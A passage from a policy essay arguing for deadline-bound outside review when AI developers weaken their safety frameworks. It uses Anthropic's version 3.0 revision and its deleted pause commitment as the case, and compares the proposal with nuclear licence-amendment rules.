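Even the simple test would have sent version 3.0 to review, because Anthropic deleted the pause commitment and said so. A review could have given outsiders time to consider the change. Thomas wrote that staff had access to early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, but the company published the final text on the day it took effect.

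Reviewers could also have required Anthropic to give a reason for each weakened commitment. Readers never got this, since they could not fully identify most of the material changes from Anthropic's own account. Reviewers could have proposed conditions too. GovAI's researchers suggested two that would have burdened the company relatively little: minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, and board approval before it deployed models above a certain capability. Anthropic would have had to accept such proposals or explain why it rejected them.

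A screening test determines only whether somebody examines a revision before it takes effect, so it could not have forbidden the change. The NRC can refuse a licence amendment because operators need a licence to run a plant, but AI developers in the United States do not need one to release a model. Northlake could therefore read its reviewers' objections and go ahead anyway. If the framework was voluntary, Northlake could also withdraw it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework and comply with it, but they may still modify it to drop a promise.

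If a law gave reviewers a veto, a developer that couldn't keep its promise would be left with GovAI's first two options or would break the promise. The veto would lead to a pause only if someone could enforce the pause. It could also hold a company to a commitment that everyone, including the reviewers, now considered a mistake.

A harsh process for declared weakenings would also give developers a reason to disguise them. If a declared weakening takes six months to approve and a "clarification" takes effect the same day, a developer will be tempted to call its weakening a clarification, especially when it is unlikely to be caught. The review of a declared weakening should therefore have a fixed deadline, as in nuclear regulation, where an operator may change its quality assurance programme if the NRC hasn't responded within 60 days. After the deadline, the developer could adopt the change,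 but it would have to publish the reviewers' objections and its replies alongside the new text. Models already in development would stay under the old text unless the reviewers approved the change, though someone would have to enforce that too.

Under this arrangement, Anthropic would have published version 3.0 as a proposal on 24 February 2026 and could have adopted it by 25 April. Karnofsky might object to the delay, since he thought the old policy was distorting the company's work every day. But he has also said he wants some friction when Anthropic revises its policy, though less than this rewrite met inside the company.
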